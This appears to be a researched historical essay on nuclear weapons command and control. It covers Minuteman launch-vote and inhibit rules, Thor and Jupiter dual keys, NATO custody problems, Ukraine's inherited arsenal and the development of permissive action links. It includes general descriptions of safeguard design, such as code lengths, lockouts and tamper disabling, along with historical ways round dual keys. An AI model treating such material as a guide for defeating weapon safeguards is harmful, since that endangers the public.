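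The committee called the last objection "questionable" and answered that procedures and training could deal with it. It had some reason to be suspicious, since the division was under pressure to keep to its schedule and reluctant to recommend changes. But its answer was too quick, because its own findings included inconsistent handling of codes and impractical security at the silos, which were both failures of procedure. An extra safeguard could easily have become a reason to leave such problems alone. That is a good argument for continuing to test the older safeguards, but not for refusing a new one.

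Cheaper proposals placed the enabling officer farther from the missile. One officer near a control center could have enabled ten missiles, or a wing commander could have enabled 150. The committee noted that each step away from the silo made sabotage easier. The version it finally recommended put the switches in the control center itself, where the same two officers who held the launch keys would operate them.

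The committee listed this serious problem as one that remained. A separate channel still protected against electrical faults and forged launch commands, because a missile that nobody had enabled would not launch in response to either. It gave much less protection against a crew that believed a false order, since that crew would enable the missiles and then turn its keys. The committee recommended a study of moving the switches to a higher level of command. The control centers did later have an unlocking panel, but according to Blair (2015), a researcher at Princeton, crews had to set it to eight zeros before 1977.

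The committee wanted more than two people involved in a launch. It asked the Air Force to determine how much each additional person would improve safety, and pointed out that these people need not be in the same place. It also wanted permanent "devil's advocate" teams to look for weaknesses. It thought the Air Force could have adopted all of the committee's proposed safety features two or three years earlier, when the system was still on paper.

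### Votes and overrides today

A normal launch still takes two votes. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article by the public affairs office of an Air Force missile wing, Wiese quotes Major Christopher Picinni, a senior code controller, as saying that "one crew can't launch by themselves". Picinni explains that the second vote prevents a center from "going rogue", and that several centers together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. The 1961 principle that one crew may delay a launch but cannot forbid it has therefore survived.

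Picinni's statement about one crew needs some qualification. The US Air Force's 2023 safety rules require a "one-vote timer" to run for at least 30 minutes, so that other centers have time to notice a single launch command and inhibit it. Such a timer would make little sense unless a single vote took effect when it ran out. One crew can therefore probably launch, but only after a delay and only if no other crew inhibits the command in time.

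The old six-hour delay lasted for decades in part of the force. The US Air Force's 1996 rules set a minimum of six hours for one type of ground equipment and 30 minutes for the others. By 2023 only the 30-minute minimum remained. The actual delays may be longer, but the rules now guarantee other crews only half an hour to object.

Other provisions make it more likely that somebody will be able to inhibit an unauthorized launch. In normal operation, at least two centers must be able to monitor and inhibit every missile in the squadron. Any crew that sees an unauthorized enable or launch command must begin to inhibit it immediately. A team must go to the silo and lock a missile in its safe position by hand if one center can launch it and no other can inhibit it, or if it has stopped responding to inhibit commands.

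The rules for a squadron with one working center are now almost the reverse of the original ones. In 1961, a sole center could launch after waiting six hours. Today, in peacetime, its crew must remove the launch codes from the equipment and keep only the inhibit code, unless the Air Force makes the missiles safe by hand instead. The panels with launch codes stay at the main base until higher command sends them out in a crisis. A sole center can therefore prevent a launch in peacetime but not cause one. The Air Force can accept this limit because it no longer has to assume that a lone center has survived an attack, since the other centers may just have equipment that isn't working.

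The published rules leave one important matter open, which is whether a vote that another center has inhibited still counts toward a later launch.

### Launch from the air

The missiles can also be set to accept launch commands by radio from an airborne command post. Picinni describes this as a remedy if all the crews on the ground have been compromised. An enemy who destroyed or corrupted all five centers would still not have disarmed the squadron. The aircraft strengthens positive control, but it also creates another route to the missiles that the ground crews have to guard.

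In normal times, the crews on the ground block commands from the aircraft with a timer, which they may not let reach zero until their emergency procedures authorize it. If an attack killed the crews, the timer would presumably run down, and the missiles would then accept commands from the aircraft. If no center can block airborne access when it is unauthorized, a team must again lock the affected missiles by hand.

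The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Airborne Launch Control System* (2022) divide control inside the aircraft as well. Two devices each hold half of the secret data needed to send launch commands. After loading the data, the crew secures the equipment with two locks, and no one person may know both combinations or hold both keys. The launch switch stays off until the crew has authenticated an order. The aircraft may not wait on alert at a base with an active missile wing, which keeps it away from the missiles it could launch.

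*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes how US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, grades the radio link between the aircraft and the silos. Under a 2020 instruction, a rate of 99 percent over the previous twelve months is fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a research organization, argues that such tests may make commanders too confident about how the system would perform in a war. The command's estimate of the chance that a weapon will reach its target assumes that the order was valid. It therefore measures positive control, and a high figure would not show that the system could stop a wrongful launch.

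These rules apply to Minuteman III, the only version still in service. Sentinel, the Air Force's planned replacement, will need its own rules and may not keep the five launch control centers per squadron or the two-vote requirement for launch.

### The fault of October 2010

On 23 October 2010, crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with fifty Minuteman III missiles, the number in a full squadron. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* reported that John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, blamed "one little circuit board" and said that for 45 minutes the crews could not tell what was happening around the missiles. In about 300 shifts underground, he had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times.

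Noonan had left the Air Force and was working for a Washington policy organization. He rejected the administration's view that the incident was minor and used it to raise doubts about Minuteman's reliability while the Senate was considering a new arms treaty with Russia. His account of the cause is therefore not an official finding. But the scale of the failure matters most for the voting system. Its rules assume that if one center fails, others can still launch or inhibit, but here one fault apparently affected all fifty missiles at once. More control centers on the same network would probably not have helped in this common-cause failure.

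The crews mainly lost positive control. They could not wrongly launch missiles they could not reach, and losing contact with its crews does not cause a missile to launch. But if Noonan was right that the crews had lost control altogether, they also could not have inhibited a command that reached the missiles by another route. The Fletcher committee had warned of this kind of problem in 1961. Minuteman sent its firing commands, safety commands and status reports through the same cables, which the committee thought made the possible failures almost impossible to analyze.

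Under the 2023 rules, if the crews cannot monitor a missile, a two-person security team must guard the silo. Somebody must also lock the missile in the safe position by hand, unless it has already shut itself down. For a whole squadron, that could mean visiting fifty silos, as resetting a primed squadron would have in 1961.

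## Dual keys and weapons on another state's soil

A dual key gives two governments control of a weapon and lets either one block a launch, whereas the officers of a Minuteman squadron all answer to the same president. The best-documented example is Thor, an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated 60 Thors from sites in eastern England, each with an American-owned 1.44-megaton warhead.

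### Thor's two keys

British politics and American law produced this division. According to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*, the British government was under pressure at home and disliked an American proposal to man the sites with US servicemen. But the McMahon Act of 1946 kept the warheads under American control. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) traces the two keys to a draft agreement of January 1958. British officials had asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over missiles on American bases, so they seem to have cared about appearances as well as control. The final agreement, signed that February, required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch.

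A launch order would have reached each squadron twice, once from the US Strategic Air Command through an American headquarters in Britain, and once from the Air Ministry in London through RAF Bomber Command. The launch took about 15 minutes. The crew checked the equipment, drew back the shelter, raised the missile, fueled it and switched it to internal power. The officers turned their keys only in the last phase, after receiving authenticated codes.

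The RAF officer's key launched the missile and the American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key. The RAF key alone would have launched the missile with an unarmed warhead, and the American key alone would have armed the warhead on a missile that stayed on the ground.

The American officer normally kept his key locked in a safe, but during the Cuban missile crisis he wore it around his neck, as RAF officers did with theirs. Apart from the keys, each country's veto depended on who was at the site, so the two vetoes were not equally strong. Only one American took part in the launch procedure, so Twigge and Scott find it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British veto. They are less sure that Britain could not have overridden the American one. Thor never had PALs, and a British crew might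 have found a way to arm its warheads, although there is no sign that any crew considered it.

The equipment had faults too. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force then corrected the problem on every missile. Another remembered thinking up ways around the dual key as "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than to exploit them. Both stories come from the officers' letters to historians long afterwards, but they fit what the Fletcher committee found in Minuteman at about the same time.

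### Warheads on the missiles

The original plan, to store the warheads away from the missiles and move them only when the international situation worsened, would have given the United States a much stronger veto than a key did. But the Thor missiles would then have taken 57 hours to prepare if the warheads were at Lakenheath, an American air base, or 24 hours if they were at the main Thor bases. With the warheads already fitted, they took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the two governments decided to fit the warheads to the missiles.

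A letter to Christian Herter, the US secretary of state, had objected that making the warhead part of a weapon that another country operated made nonsense of American custody. The letter argued that the only real control left to the United States was one of the firing keys, and that the ally, which held the other key, could claim "exclusive custody" on the same grounds. This objection seems right. The United States could still use its key to veto an ordinary launch, but it no longer had the much simpler protection of keeping the warhead somewhere else.

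The dual key also did not control preparations for a launch. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross put Bomber Command on alert, and 59 of the 60 Thors came to 15 minutes' readiness. British rules allowed him to do this on his own authority, and he apparently did not consult the Americans. The American headquarters in Britain must have noticed, but historians have found no indication that senior leaders in Washington knew. Those leaders were meanwhile treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Soviet intentions. If Moscow had interpreted the Thors' readiness the same way, one ally acting alone could have made the crisis worse, even though neither government had turned a key.

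### Jupiter

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. As with Thor, the host country was to operate the missile while American custodians controlled the warhead. The Jupiters came under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general, whereas under the Thor agreement each of the two governments had its own line of command to the squadrons. Even close allies were unsure how the Jupiter arrangement worked. On 28 October 1962 the British prime minister's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey.

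Congress had worried about both deployments before the crisis. A State Department summary from early 1961 describes a secret study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress. In the study, the committee called a Jupiter site in Italy vulnerable to sabotage. It also opposed building the Turkish sites, partly because of political instability in Turkey, and suggested giving NATO Polaris missiles instead. The committee's chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, raised the possibility of a coup in Italy. Under a dual-key arrangement, the other keyholder is supposed to be a government, and the committee was asking what would happen if a group of officers replaced it.

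### The alert aircraft of 1960

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy went to Europe in November and December 1960 and inspected 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries. They concluded that American custody was "fictional". Holifield explained why in the committee's *Executive Session* (1962), a secret hearing with General Lyman Lemnitzer. He said the United States had custody in the technical sense that the law required, but for practical purposes it had turned the weapons over to its allies.

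The worst cases were allied fighter-bombers on quick-reaction alert, with American bombs already attached and allied pilots close by. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, asked a young American soldier guarding some German aircraft what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. In the version that Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* repeats, the sentry, who was 18 and carried a carbine, said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. In Agnew's recollection on film, which the National Security Archive's *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* quotes, the sentry was unsure what to do, and Agnew gave him the same advice. A bullet was far more likely to ruin the bomb than to cause a nuclear explosion, because the explosive in a nuclear weapon has to fire in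 a precise pattern.

Agnew told this story for decades and may have embellished it. The State Department also suspected that the visitors had found what they hoped to find. But the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave a very similar description in February 1961, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. At one base, two armed F-84F aircraft could take off within five minutes. Four guards stood outside the fence around them. One American serviceman was inside with the bombs, and an American officer sat by a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Wiesner said the allied force could simply take off with the weapons if it wanted to. He thought the arrangement broke American law, although he believed the Thors in Britain complied with it.

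On paper, no ally could use an American weapon without American consent, whether it was carried by a Thor or an alert aircraft. A Thor launched without the American key would have carried an unarmed warhead, but an F-84F would have carried a working bomb even if the American custodian did nothing, because no step between the ready room and the target required his action. He could stop the flight only by using force, within a few minutes, against allied pilots he saw every day. He also had to be certain that nobody had authorized the flight, and communications were poor. Wiesner mentioned a four-hour delay at one location, and Holifield's group found a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

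Even a real key could fail to protect a weapon if its holder was careless. Marvin Stern, a Defense Department official at the February meeting, recalled that a congressman had found the American key to one weapon hanging on a control room wall. Anyone in the room could have turned both keys.

Parts of the American government had known very little about this. The United States had assured the Soviet Union that it kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons stockpiled for NATO forces. According to another State Department memorandum, diplomats asked the Pentagon for the detailed custody arrangements only after this assurance, and the Pentagon had never volunteered them.

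In its study, the committee proposed at least two American guards for every weapon in transit, American vehicles to evacuate warheads, and American means of destroying them if necessary. It also listed more fundamental options, in which the United States could take back full possession, return to storing warheads apart from aircraft and missiles, openly accept joint possession, or hand the weapons to a NATO force or to individual allies. The Kennedy administration held back most new deployments to allied forces while it studied the problem. By the May 1962 briefing documented in the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), Kennedy had decided to resume these deployments, and the government was developing a coded lock to make an ally's possession of a bomb less dangerous.

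A lock of this kind could also have given the host government a veto. At the February 1961 meeting, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter suggested giving host countries their own code, so that nobody could use a weapon without both codes. The officials present thought it perfectly feasible to require separate signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host. This would have put a dual or even triple key inside the weapon itself, so it would not have mattered who held the aircraft. The United States instead chose locks whose codes it alone controlled.

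### Orders for the Turkish Jupiters

The new lock was not yet on the Jupiters in Turkey when the Cuban missile crisis began. Sandia's *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968) dates the request for a Jupiter lock to April 1962. The engineers released a design on 25 September and had fitted it to two warheads by 29 September, which required skipping some of the normal development steps.

Kennedy worried that a Soviet attack on Turkey, perhaps in reprisal for American action against Cuba, would lead someone there to fire the Jupiter missiles under existing NATO plans. On his orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff instructed the American command in Europe that nobody was to fire the Jupiters without the president's specific authorization, even under attack. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to destroy the missiles or make them unusable.

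The custodians now had clear instructions, which the sentry in Germany had lacked. But they would still have had to overpower the people around them or act before they could, possibly during a bombardment, and destroy their own side's weapons at the start of a war. The order also covered Americans. A custodian who believed that war had begun might have turned his key willingly.

### Did cruise missiles need a British key?

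Thor's dual key was an exception even in Britain. The country hosted American nuclear weapons from 1954 to 2006, including those on bombers and, from March 1961, on Polaris submarines at Holy Loch in Scotland (Gower 2020). Britain had no key to the weapons on either. It relied on an understanding, reached in 1951 and 1952, that the two governments would jointly decide on the use of American bases in an emergency.

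The question returned when NATO decided in 1979 to deploy ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe. The US Air Force would own and operate all 160 missiles planned for Britain. Critics, including David Owen of the Social Democratic Party and some Conservatives who otherwise supported the missiles, wanted a British key because an understanding cannot physically stop a launch, and a president under attack might have only minutes to consult anyone. They also had the precedent of Thor. Their case gained force in October 1983, when the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, despite Margaret Thatcher's objections. The first cruise missiles arrived in Britain a few weeks later.

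Thatcher's government replied that the joint-decision understanding was sufficient and that demanding a key would signal distrust of an ally. A British key would also have raised an awkward question for West Germany, which was taking American missiles too but did not want to appear to have any control over nuclear weapons. A British veto might also have weakened deterrence, since Moscow could hope to frighten Britain into using it. NATO as a whole had the same difficulty. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes how the alliance tried to consult its non-nuclear members without giving them a veto, and kept the procedure vague to avoid a split.

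The government's other argument was cost. In Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, Lord Kennet asked what a British "finger on the safety catch" would cost. Lord Belstead answered for the government that Britain had owned and manned Thor and had paid for almost everything except the American custodians, and then turned to the price of buying 160 cruise missiles. He treated a key as part of ownership, but the comparison with Thor was weaker than it sounded. By the Harrington Museum's account, the United States had agreed in 1957 to bear all of Thor's dollar costs while Britain set aside £10 million to build the sites, so Britain had obtained its key without paying the full price of the missiles.

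British records made public later partly support the critics. During the Cuban missile crisis, Britain's military chiefs expected Washington to notify them before it attacked Cuba, but thought this might mean "information rather than consultation". Sir Harold Caccia, the senior official at the Foreign Office, expected the same. This shows how little consultation senior British officials expected when a decision was urgent. It does not show that the United States would have broken the understanding on British bases, which did not cover an attack on Cuba. Britain never got a key to the cruise missiles, and the last of them left in 1991 under an arms control treaty.

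### NATO's bombs today

The shared weapons that remain in Europe are B61 gravity bombs. Outside researchers estimate that the United States keeps about 100 of them at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Some concluded from flight records from July 2025 that a number had also returned to Britain. The bombs have PALs, and American personnel guard them. They are stored in the floors of the aircraft shelters, up to four in each vault. A small crew can raise and load them within minutes, so there is much less reason than before to leave bombs on parked aircraft.

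In wartime, some of the host countries would supply the aircraft and pilots. NATO's stated procedure requires political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorization from the American president. The host has no key or code, but it can block delivery by refusing to fly, much like the British half of the Thor arrangement. This works less well where American aircraft would carry the bombs, because the host would have to stop an ally's planes from taking off.

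Possession can still become a problem. Greece and Turkey, which both had American weapons on their soil, came close to war in 1974. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik, the base where the American bombs are stored, and arrested its Turkish commander. There is no evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. Anyone who had tried would have faced guards, a vault and a coded lock, whereas the pilots of 1960 faced one sentry.

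### Ukraine's inherited warheads

Ukraine had the opposite problem from the United States in 1960. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and several dozen heavy bombers on its territory. It also had thousands of smaller weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine physically held one of the largest arsenals in the world, but Moscow kept the launch codes and the communications network that carried launch orders.

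Under an accord signed at Minsk that December, the Russian president was to decide on any use of the weapons in agreement with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. This gave Ukraine a veto on paper but no key to enforce it. Its position resembled Britain's with the cruise missiles, except that its partner was also the country it most feared. Ukraine took over the bases and sought oaths of loyalty from the troops there. Its leaders also wanted a technical means of blocking a launch, which would have given them negative control without the ability to fire.

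Analysts still disagree about whether Ukraine could have gained full operational control of the weapons. The most often repeated estimate is that it would have taken 12 to 18 months. Those who believe it was possible point to Ukraine's missile industry, which had designed the SS-24 missile in Dnipropetrovsk and guidance equipment for the SS-19 in Kharkiv. Engineers with that knowledge and unlimited access to the missiles might eventually have bypassed or replaced the Soviet locks. The bombers' weapons might have taken less time because they did not depend on the missile launch network.

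Skeptics have answered that getting past the locks would have been only part of the work. The missiles were built to hit the United States, and Ukraine would have had to retarget them at Russia, parts of which lay inside their minimum range. Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads, so the arsenal would have decayed without Russian help. It would also have needed its own command and early-warning systems. On this view, a usable and lasting deterrent would have taken many years and a great deal of money. The two positions are partly compatible, because Ukraine might have been able to fire a few weapons long before it could maintain a reliable force.

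The months of work would have been dangerous in themselves. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. Steven Miller replied in the same issue that the attempt could make Ukraine less safe, partly because it might provoke a Russian attack. A state with good engineers can eventually get past a lock, but a lock that holds for a year gives the weapon's owner that long to notice and respond.

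Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the warheads in return for security assurances, compensation and fuel for its nuclear power stations, and the last warheads left in 1996. Possessing them had therefore given Ukraine some bargaining power, even without operational control. Russia's later invasions have led many Ukrainians to think their country gave up the weapons for too little in return.

### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

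Pakistan made its own nuclear weapons and had both possession and operational control of them. It worried that accepting a foreign lock might mean losing operational control. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States wanted to help Pakistan protect its arsenal from theft and extremists. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in November 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million on this effort, including on helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment. American officials had also debated sharing PAL technology but decided against it, partly for legal reasons.

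Pakistani officials suspected that American technology inside their warheads could include a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons. No public evidence shows that anyone planned such a device. But Pakistan would have found it very hard to prove that complicated foreign equipment did not contain one, and letting American engineers help install the equipment could have revealed how the warheads worked. A hidden switch would have given the United States a veto that Pakistan had never agreed to and might have discovered only in a war. Pakistan has said that it developed its own coded locks.

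## Permissive action links

The coded lock that gave the United States firmer control of its weapons in Europe began as a device to prevent accidents. By 1960 engineers at Sandia were fitting warheads with environmental sensors, but these could not protect atomic demolition munitions. Soldiers carry these charges to the target and leave them with a timer running, which produces no conditions distinctive enough for a sensor to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented an electromechanical switch that could be used instead. It sat inside the weapon's case and closed only after receiving a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. The pulses took the place of a distinctive environment, and an accident was unlikely to reproduce them.

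Stevens's *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), a history by the engineer who had finished Sandia's 1961 safety report, describes how Harold Agnew came to see the other use for the switch. Two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, told him about the work on the switch in a routine briefing in 1960. Agnew then toured the NATO bases with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and, on his return, connected the switch with the committee's worry about custody. If only Americans knew the code, an ally could have the bomb on its aircraft but be unable to use it.

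Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing of the committee in Washington. Two American custodians, who each knew two digits of a four-digit code, would plug a controller into the weapon and enter the code by turning the controller's knobs. Small gears inside the weapon would then unlock it in 30 to 150 seconds.

The armed services opposed the lock almost unanimously. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a lock could not make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Three high-level committees studied the matter between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. In some of their studies they recommended no lock, judging guards and procedures sufficient. The services did get the device's name changed. According to Stevens, Sandia had called it a "prescribed action link", and the services insisted on "permissive". Some accounts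 give the original word as "proscribed", which would explain the objection better.

### Kennedy's order

*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which President Kennedy signed on 6 June 1962, committed the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands. The order covered weapons for both American and allied forces and called for urgent research on more advanced locks.

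Kennedy was acting on a 29 May paper in which Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, compared five programs. The cheapest would have covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million by June 1963. Kennedy chose the most expensive, which also covered American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The request for the money was still before Congress in September 1962, so the claim, still repeated, that the conversion was complete by that month cannot be right.

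Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of technical difficulty: stopping a single psychotic individual, meeting the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought that existing measures at least partly dealt with the psychotic individual, and that no available lock could fully deal with seizure. He asked what the best available equipment could do and how soon the AEC could install it, rather than designing the program around any one of these purposes.

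Aircraft bombs and longer-range missiles would get the electromechanical lock. Bombs that were hard to modify would instead get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, and the weapon could not work without that plug. Custodians would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. The program had no equipment for Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might take close to the front, where an enemy was most likely to capture it.

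The order went further than the lock's sponsors in Congress wanted. In September 1962 Chet Holifield told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that its members had wanted locks to protect against saboteurs or a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country. He saw no need for them on weapons aboard American ships or on others wholly in American hands, where they might only cause delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to become NATO's supreme commander, shared this concern. He expected communications in a nuclear war to be tenuous, and feared that American troops would be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He thought a device rushed into service could leave them "disarmed in effect".

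Why Kennedy included American forces is not entirely clear. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, argues that officials presented the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, although a deranged American officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. This argument gives too much weight to the order of the list, which was arranged by technical difficulty. The chapter also describes the memorandum as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which came four months later. Diplomacy may also have mattered. Holifield complained that Kennedy's advisers wanted to treat all NATO forces uniformly, and that the United States had already taken two-stage (thermonuclear) weapons away from its own alert units because it would not assign them to allied ones. Putting locks only on allied weapons would have been another visible sign of distrust.

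Wiesner answered Lemnitzer's fear by noting that any level of command could hold the combination. If circumstances demanded it, the government could release the combination to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready as it had been without a lock, but this conceded a good deal, because the lock would no longer improve control over it.

The locks also let commanders disperse weapons from storage in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, without giving every local unit the power to use them. This advantage is the usual explanation for why the military eventually accepted PALs.

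Military acceptance of the locks was slow and incomplete. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the program ahead of almost everything else, and Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help officers devise a system for managing and releasing the codes. It sent more when the locks' batteries and chargers began to fail. Stevens credits these engineers with calming some of the "extreme resentment" among the troops, but much later he still met officers who thought that civilians had forced unreliable hardware on them.

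### From three digits to twelve

The locks improved over about two decades, and published accounts sort them roughly as follows.

| Type | Code length | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four or five | Blocks a socket, a circuit or a control panel; on later versions two people can each hold half the code |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew enters the code with a portable controller |
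| Category B | Four digits | Similar switch for bombs; some crews can operate it from the cockpit; users can check the code, change it or relock the weapon |
| Category C | Six digits | Locks up after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, for unlocking groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes; has an emergency stop |

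These accounts rest on partial information and do not fully agree. Some give category A a five-digit code. Most leave out category C, which may be a late version of category B, since later category B locks also limited the number of wrong tries. None describes a category E. The later mechanical locks had four digits in one account and five in another, in which both keyholders knew the middle digit.

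A longer code helps most when the lock also limits the number of wrong guesses. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, six allow a million and twelve allow a trillion. A thief who gets ten tries at a six-digit code has one chance in 100,000 of guessing it, whereas a thief with unlimited tries will eventually succeed. The real limits are secret, so ten is only an illustration. Twelve digits may be close to the practical maximum, since according to Anderson, the American weapons laboratories found that people could not use longer passwords under battlefield conditions.

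Engineers also had to decide how many weapons should share a code. If they all shared one, a technician who opened a single bomb to replace its power supply might learn the code for the whole stockpile. But giving each weapon its own code would require a headquarters to send thousands of codes during a war. Group codes, each shared by a small batch of weapons, were a compromise.

After Kennedy's memorandum, officials wanted one message from the president to unlock the whole arsenal, so the system had to translate a master code into many batch codes. When American strategy later moved away from all-out retaliation, the president also needed to be able to unlock only part of it, such as the nuclear artillery in Germany. The system can derive a single weapon's code from the master code, but a technician who learns that weapon's code must not be able to use it to work out the master code.

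Anderson says that American systems now achieve this with public-key cryptography, in which one key can be made public without revealing the matching secret key. Sandia course material from 1998 mentioned a lock based on public-key cryptography only as a prototype that nobody had deployed. Both accounts may be right, since the system that distributes the codes can use public-key cryptography even if the lock does not.

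A training code lets crews practice by producing a realistic response during an exercise while leaving the weapon locked. Crews can also change the codes in the field, which lets them secure the weapons again after a crisis in which they received the real codes and then stood down. A new code management system became fully operational in November 2001 and made recoding faster. By the spring of 2004 it served every American PAL.

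### Accidents and deliberate misuse

The PAL grew out of work on accidents, but Sandia soon separated it from safety devices. Stevens says the two shared no hardware and different departments designed them. Each is a switch that normally interrupts the arming circuit, and a weapon cannot detonate until both have closed. A safety switch should close as late as possible, when the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, but a PAL should close as soon as practical after a proper order arrives, because a force with locked weapons is not ready to fight.

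They also face different tests. Engineers can estimate how often fires, crashes and lightning will produce a given electrical fault, and they set a limit of one in a million on the chance that an accident would cause a nuclear detonation. Stevens thought nobody could put a meaningful probability on deliberate misuse, because it depends on who is trying and what they know.

The main safety devices in modern American weapons are strong links and weak links. A strong link is a robust switch that keeps stray electricity away from the detonation system. Weapons of this design have one strong link that closes when it receives a unique signal showing that a person intends to use the weapon, and another that closes when it senses the right flight path. The unique signal is a pattern of about two dozen bits that a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce. If each strong link fails in fewer than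 one accident in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both will fail in fewer than one in a million. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks early in an accident, such as a capacitor that melts in a fire before the strong links fail.

These safety features would not stop a thief who understood the weapon, and they are not meant to. The unique signal has to be a pattern that lightning could not produce, but it is usually not classified. A PAL code does not need such a pattern, though it has to be secret. The American rule for a nuclear detonation therefore requires authorization, the right environment and a clear signal of intent, and the PAL enforces only authorization.

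An unlocked or bypassed safety device matters even when the PAL is still locked, as the B61-5 bomb illustrates. It stood on alert under aging F-4 aircraft that could not send the unique signal in flight, so the ground crew had to either send it before takeoff or turn a bypass switch on the bomb's case. The Air Force chose the bypass, which left the bombs on alert with one of their two safety features disabled. Stevens had argued that the crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he understood to be as late as practicable. That would have kept both protections in place throughout peacetime alert.

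### Ruining the weapon instead of freeing it

Wiesner told Kennedy that no lock could fully protect a stolen weapon until engineers found a way to make the weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Scientists at Livermore, a weapons design laboratory in California, were already working on this because they had decided in 1961 that they could not build an indestructible lock.

The AEC moved the work to Sandia in 1963. The engineers had no specification to meet because nobody had defined the threats. Stevens recounts that Sandia set up "blackhat" teams to play the adversary against the designers, and hired two outside organizations to do the same because its own staff were so specialized. By 1964 the approach had worked in demonstrations, but Sandia had to shelve the technology until a customer wanted it. Designers later built this kind of protection into category D and F locks.

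In these weapons, an attempt to get past the lock damages parts needed for a nuclear explosion, and only the factory can repair them. Some methods of disabling the weapon could scatter plutonium, which is a serious hazard but far less serious than a nuclear detonation. Anderson notes that the designers assume a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works. The disabling mechanism therefore has to work reliably in every bomb. Very small weapons may not have room for a lock buried deep inside, so the military keeps them in containers that sense tampering.

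Descriptions also differ on how much protection this gives. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in 1987 that even a thief with the weapon, its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed to be unable to detonate it without the code. American military guidance more cautiously refers to delaying unauthorized use, and the political scientist Vipin Narang also describes the PAL as a device for delay. The stronger claim concerns the most advanced locks, and outsiders cannot check it. Delay is enough if the owner knows the weapon is missing and can recover or destroy it in time.

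### Who holds the code

A PAL code is separate from both the launch order and the authenticator that crews use to check that order. The card an American president carries contains values that prove the president's identity, but no PAL codes. The armed forces keep the codes at lower levels. Many headquarters appear to have them, as do some air bases, apparently in encrypted form, but the commanders of individual weapons do not hold them in normal times.

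To unlock a weapon, a headquarters would send the code down the chain of command, and a custodial team or aircrew would enter it through a controller. Cotter, who helped design the system, wrote that when planners decided how widely to distribute the codes, they gave high priority to making sure the force would survive an attack. By the end of 1964, people who managed the codes in the United States were subject to their own version of the two-person rule. *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee* (Howard, 1964) describes a process that used two teams.

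On the alert aircraft of 1960, an American refusal depended on the sentry who had to enforce it. Once the PAL locked the bomb, a headquarters hundreds of miles away could veto its use by not sending the code. The pilot could still refuse to fly and the custodian could still refuse to enter the code, but neither could use the bomb without permission from headquarters.

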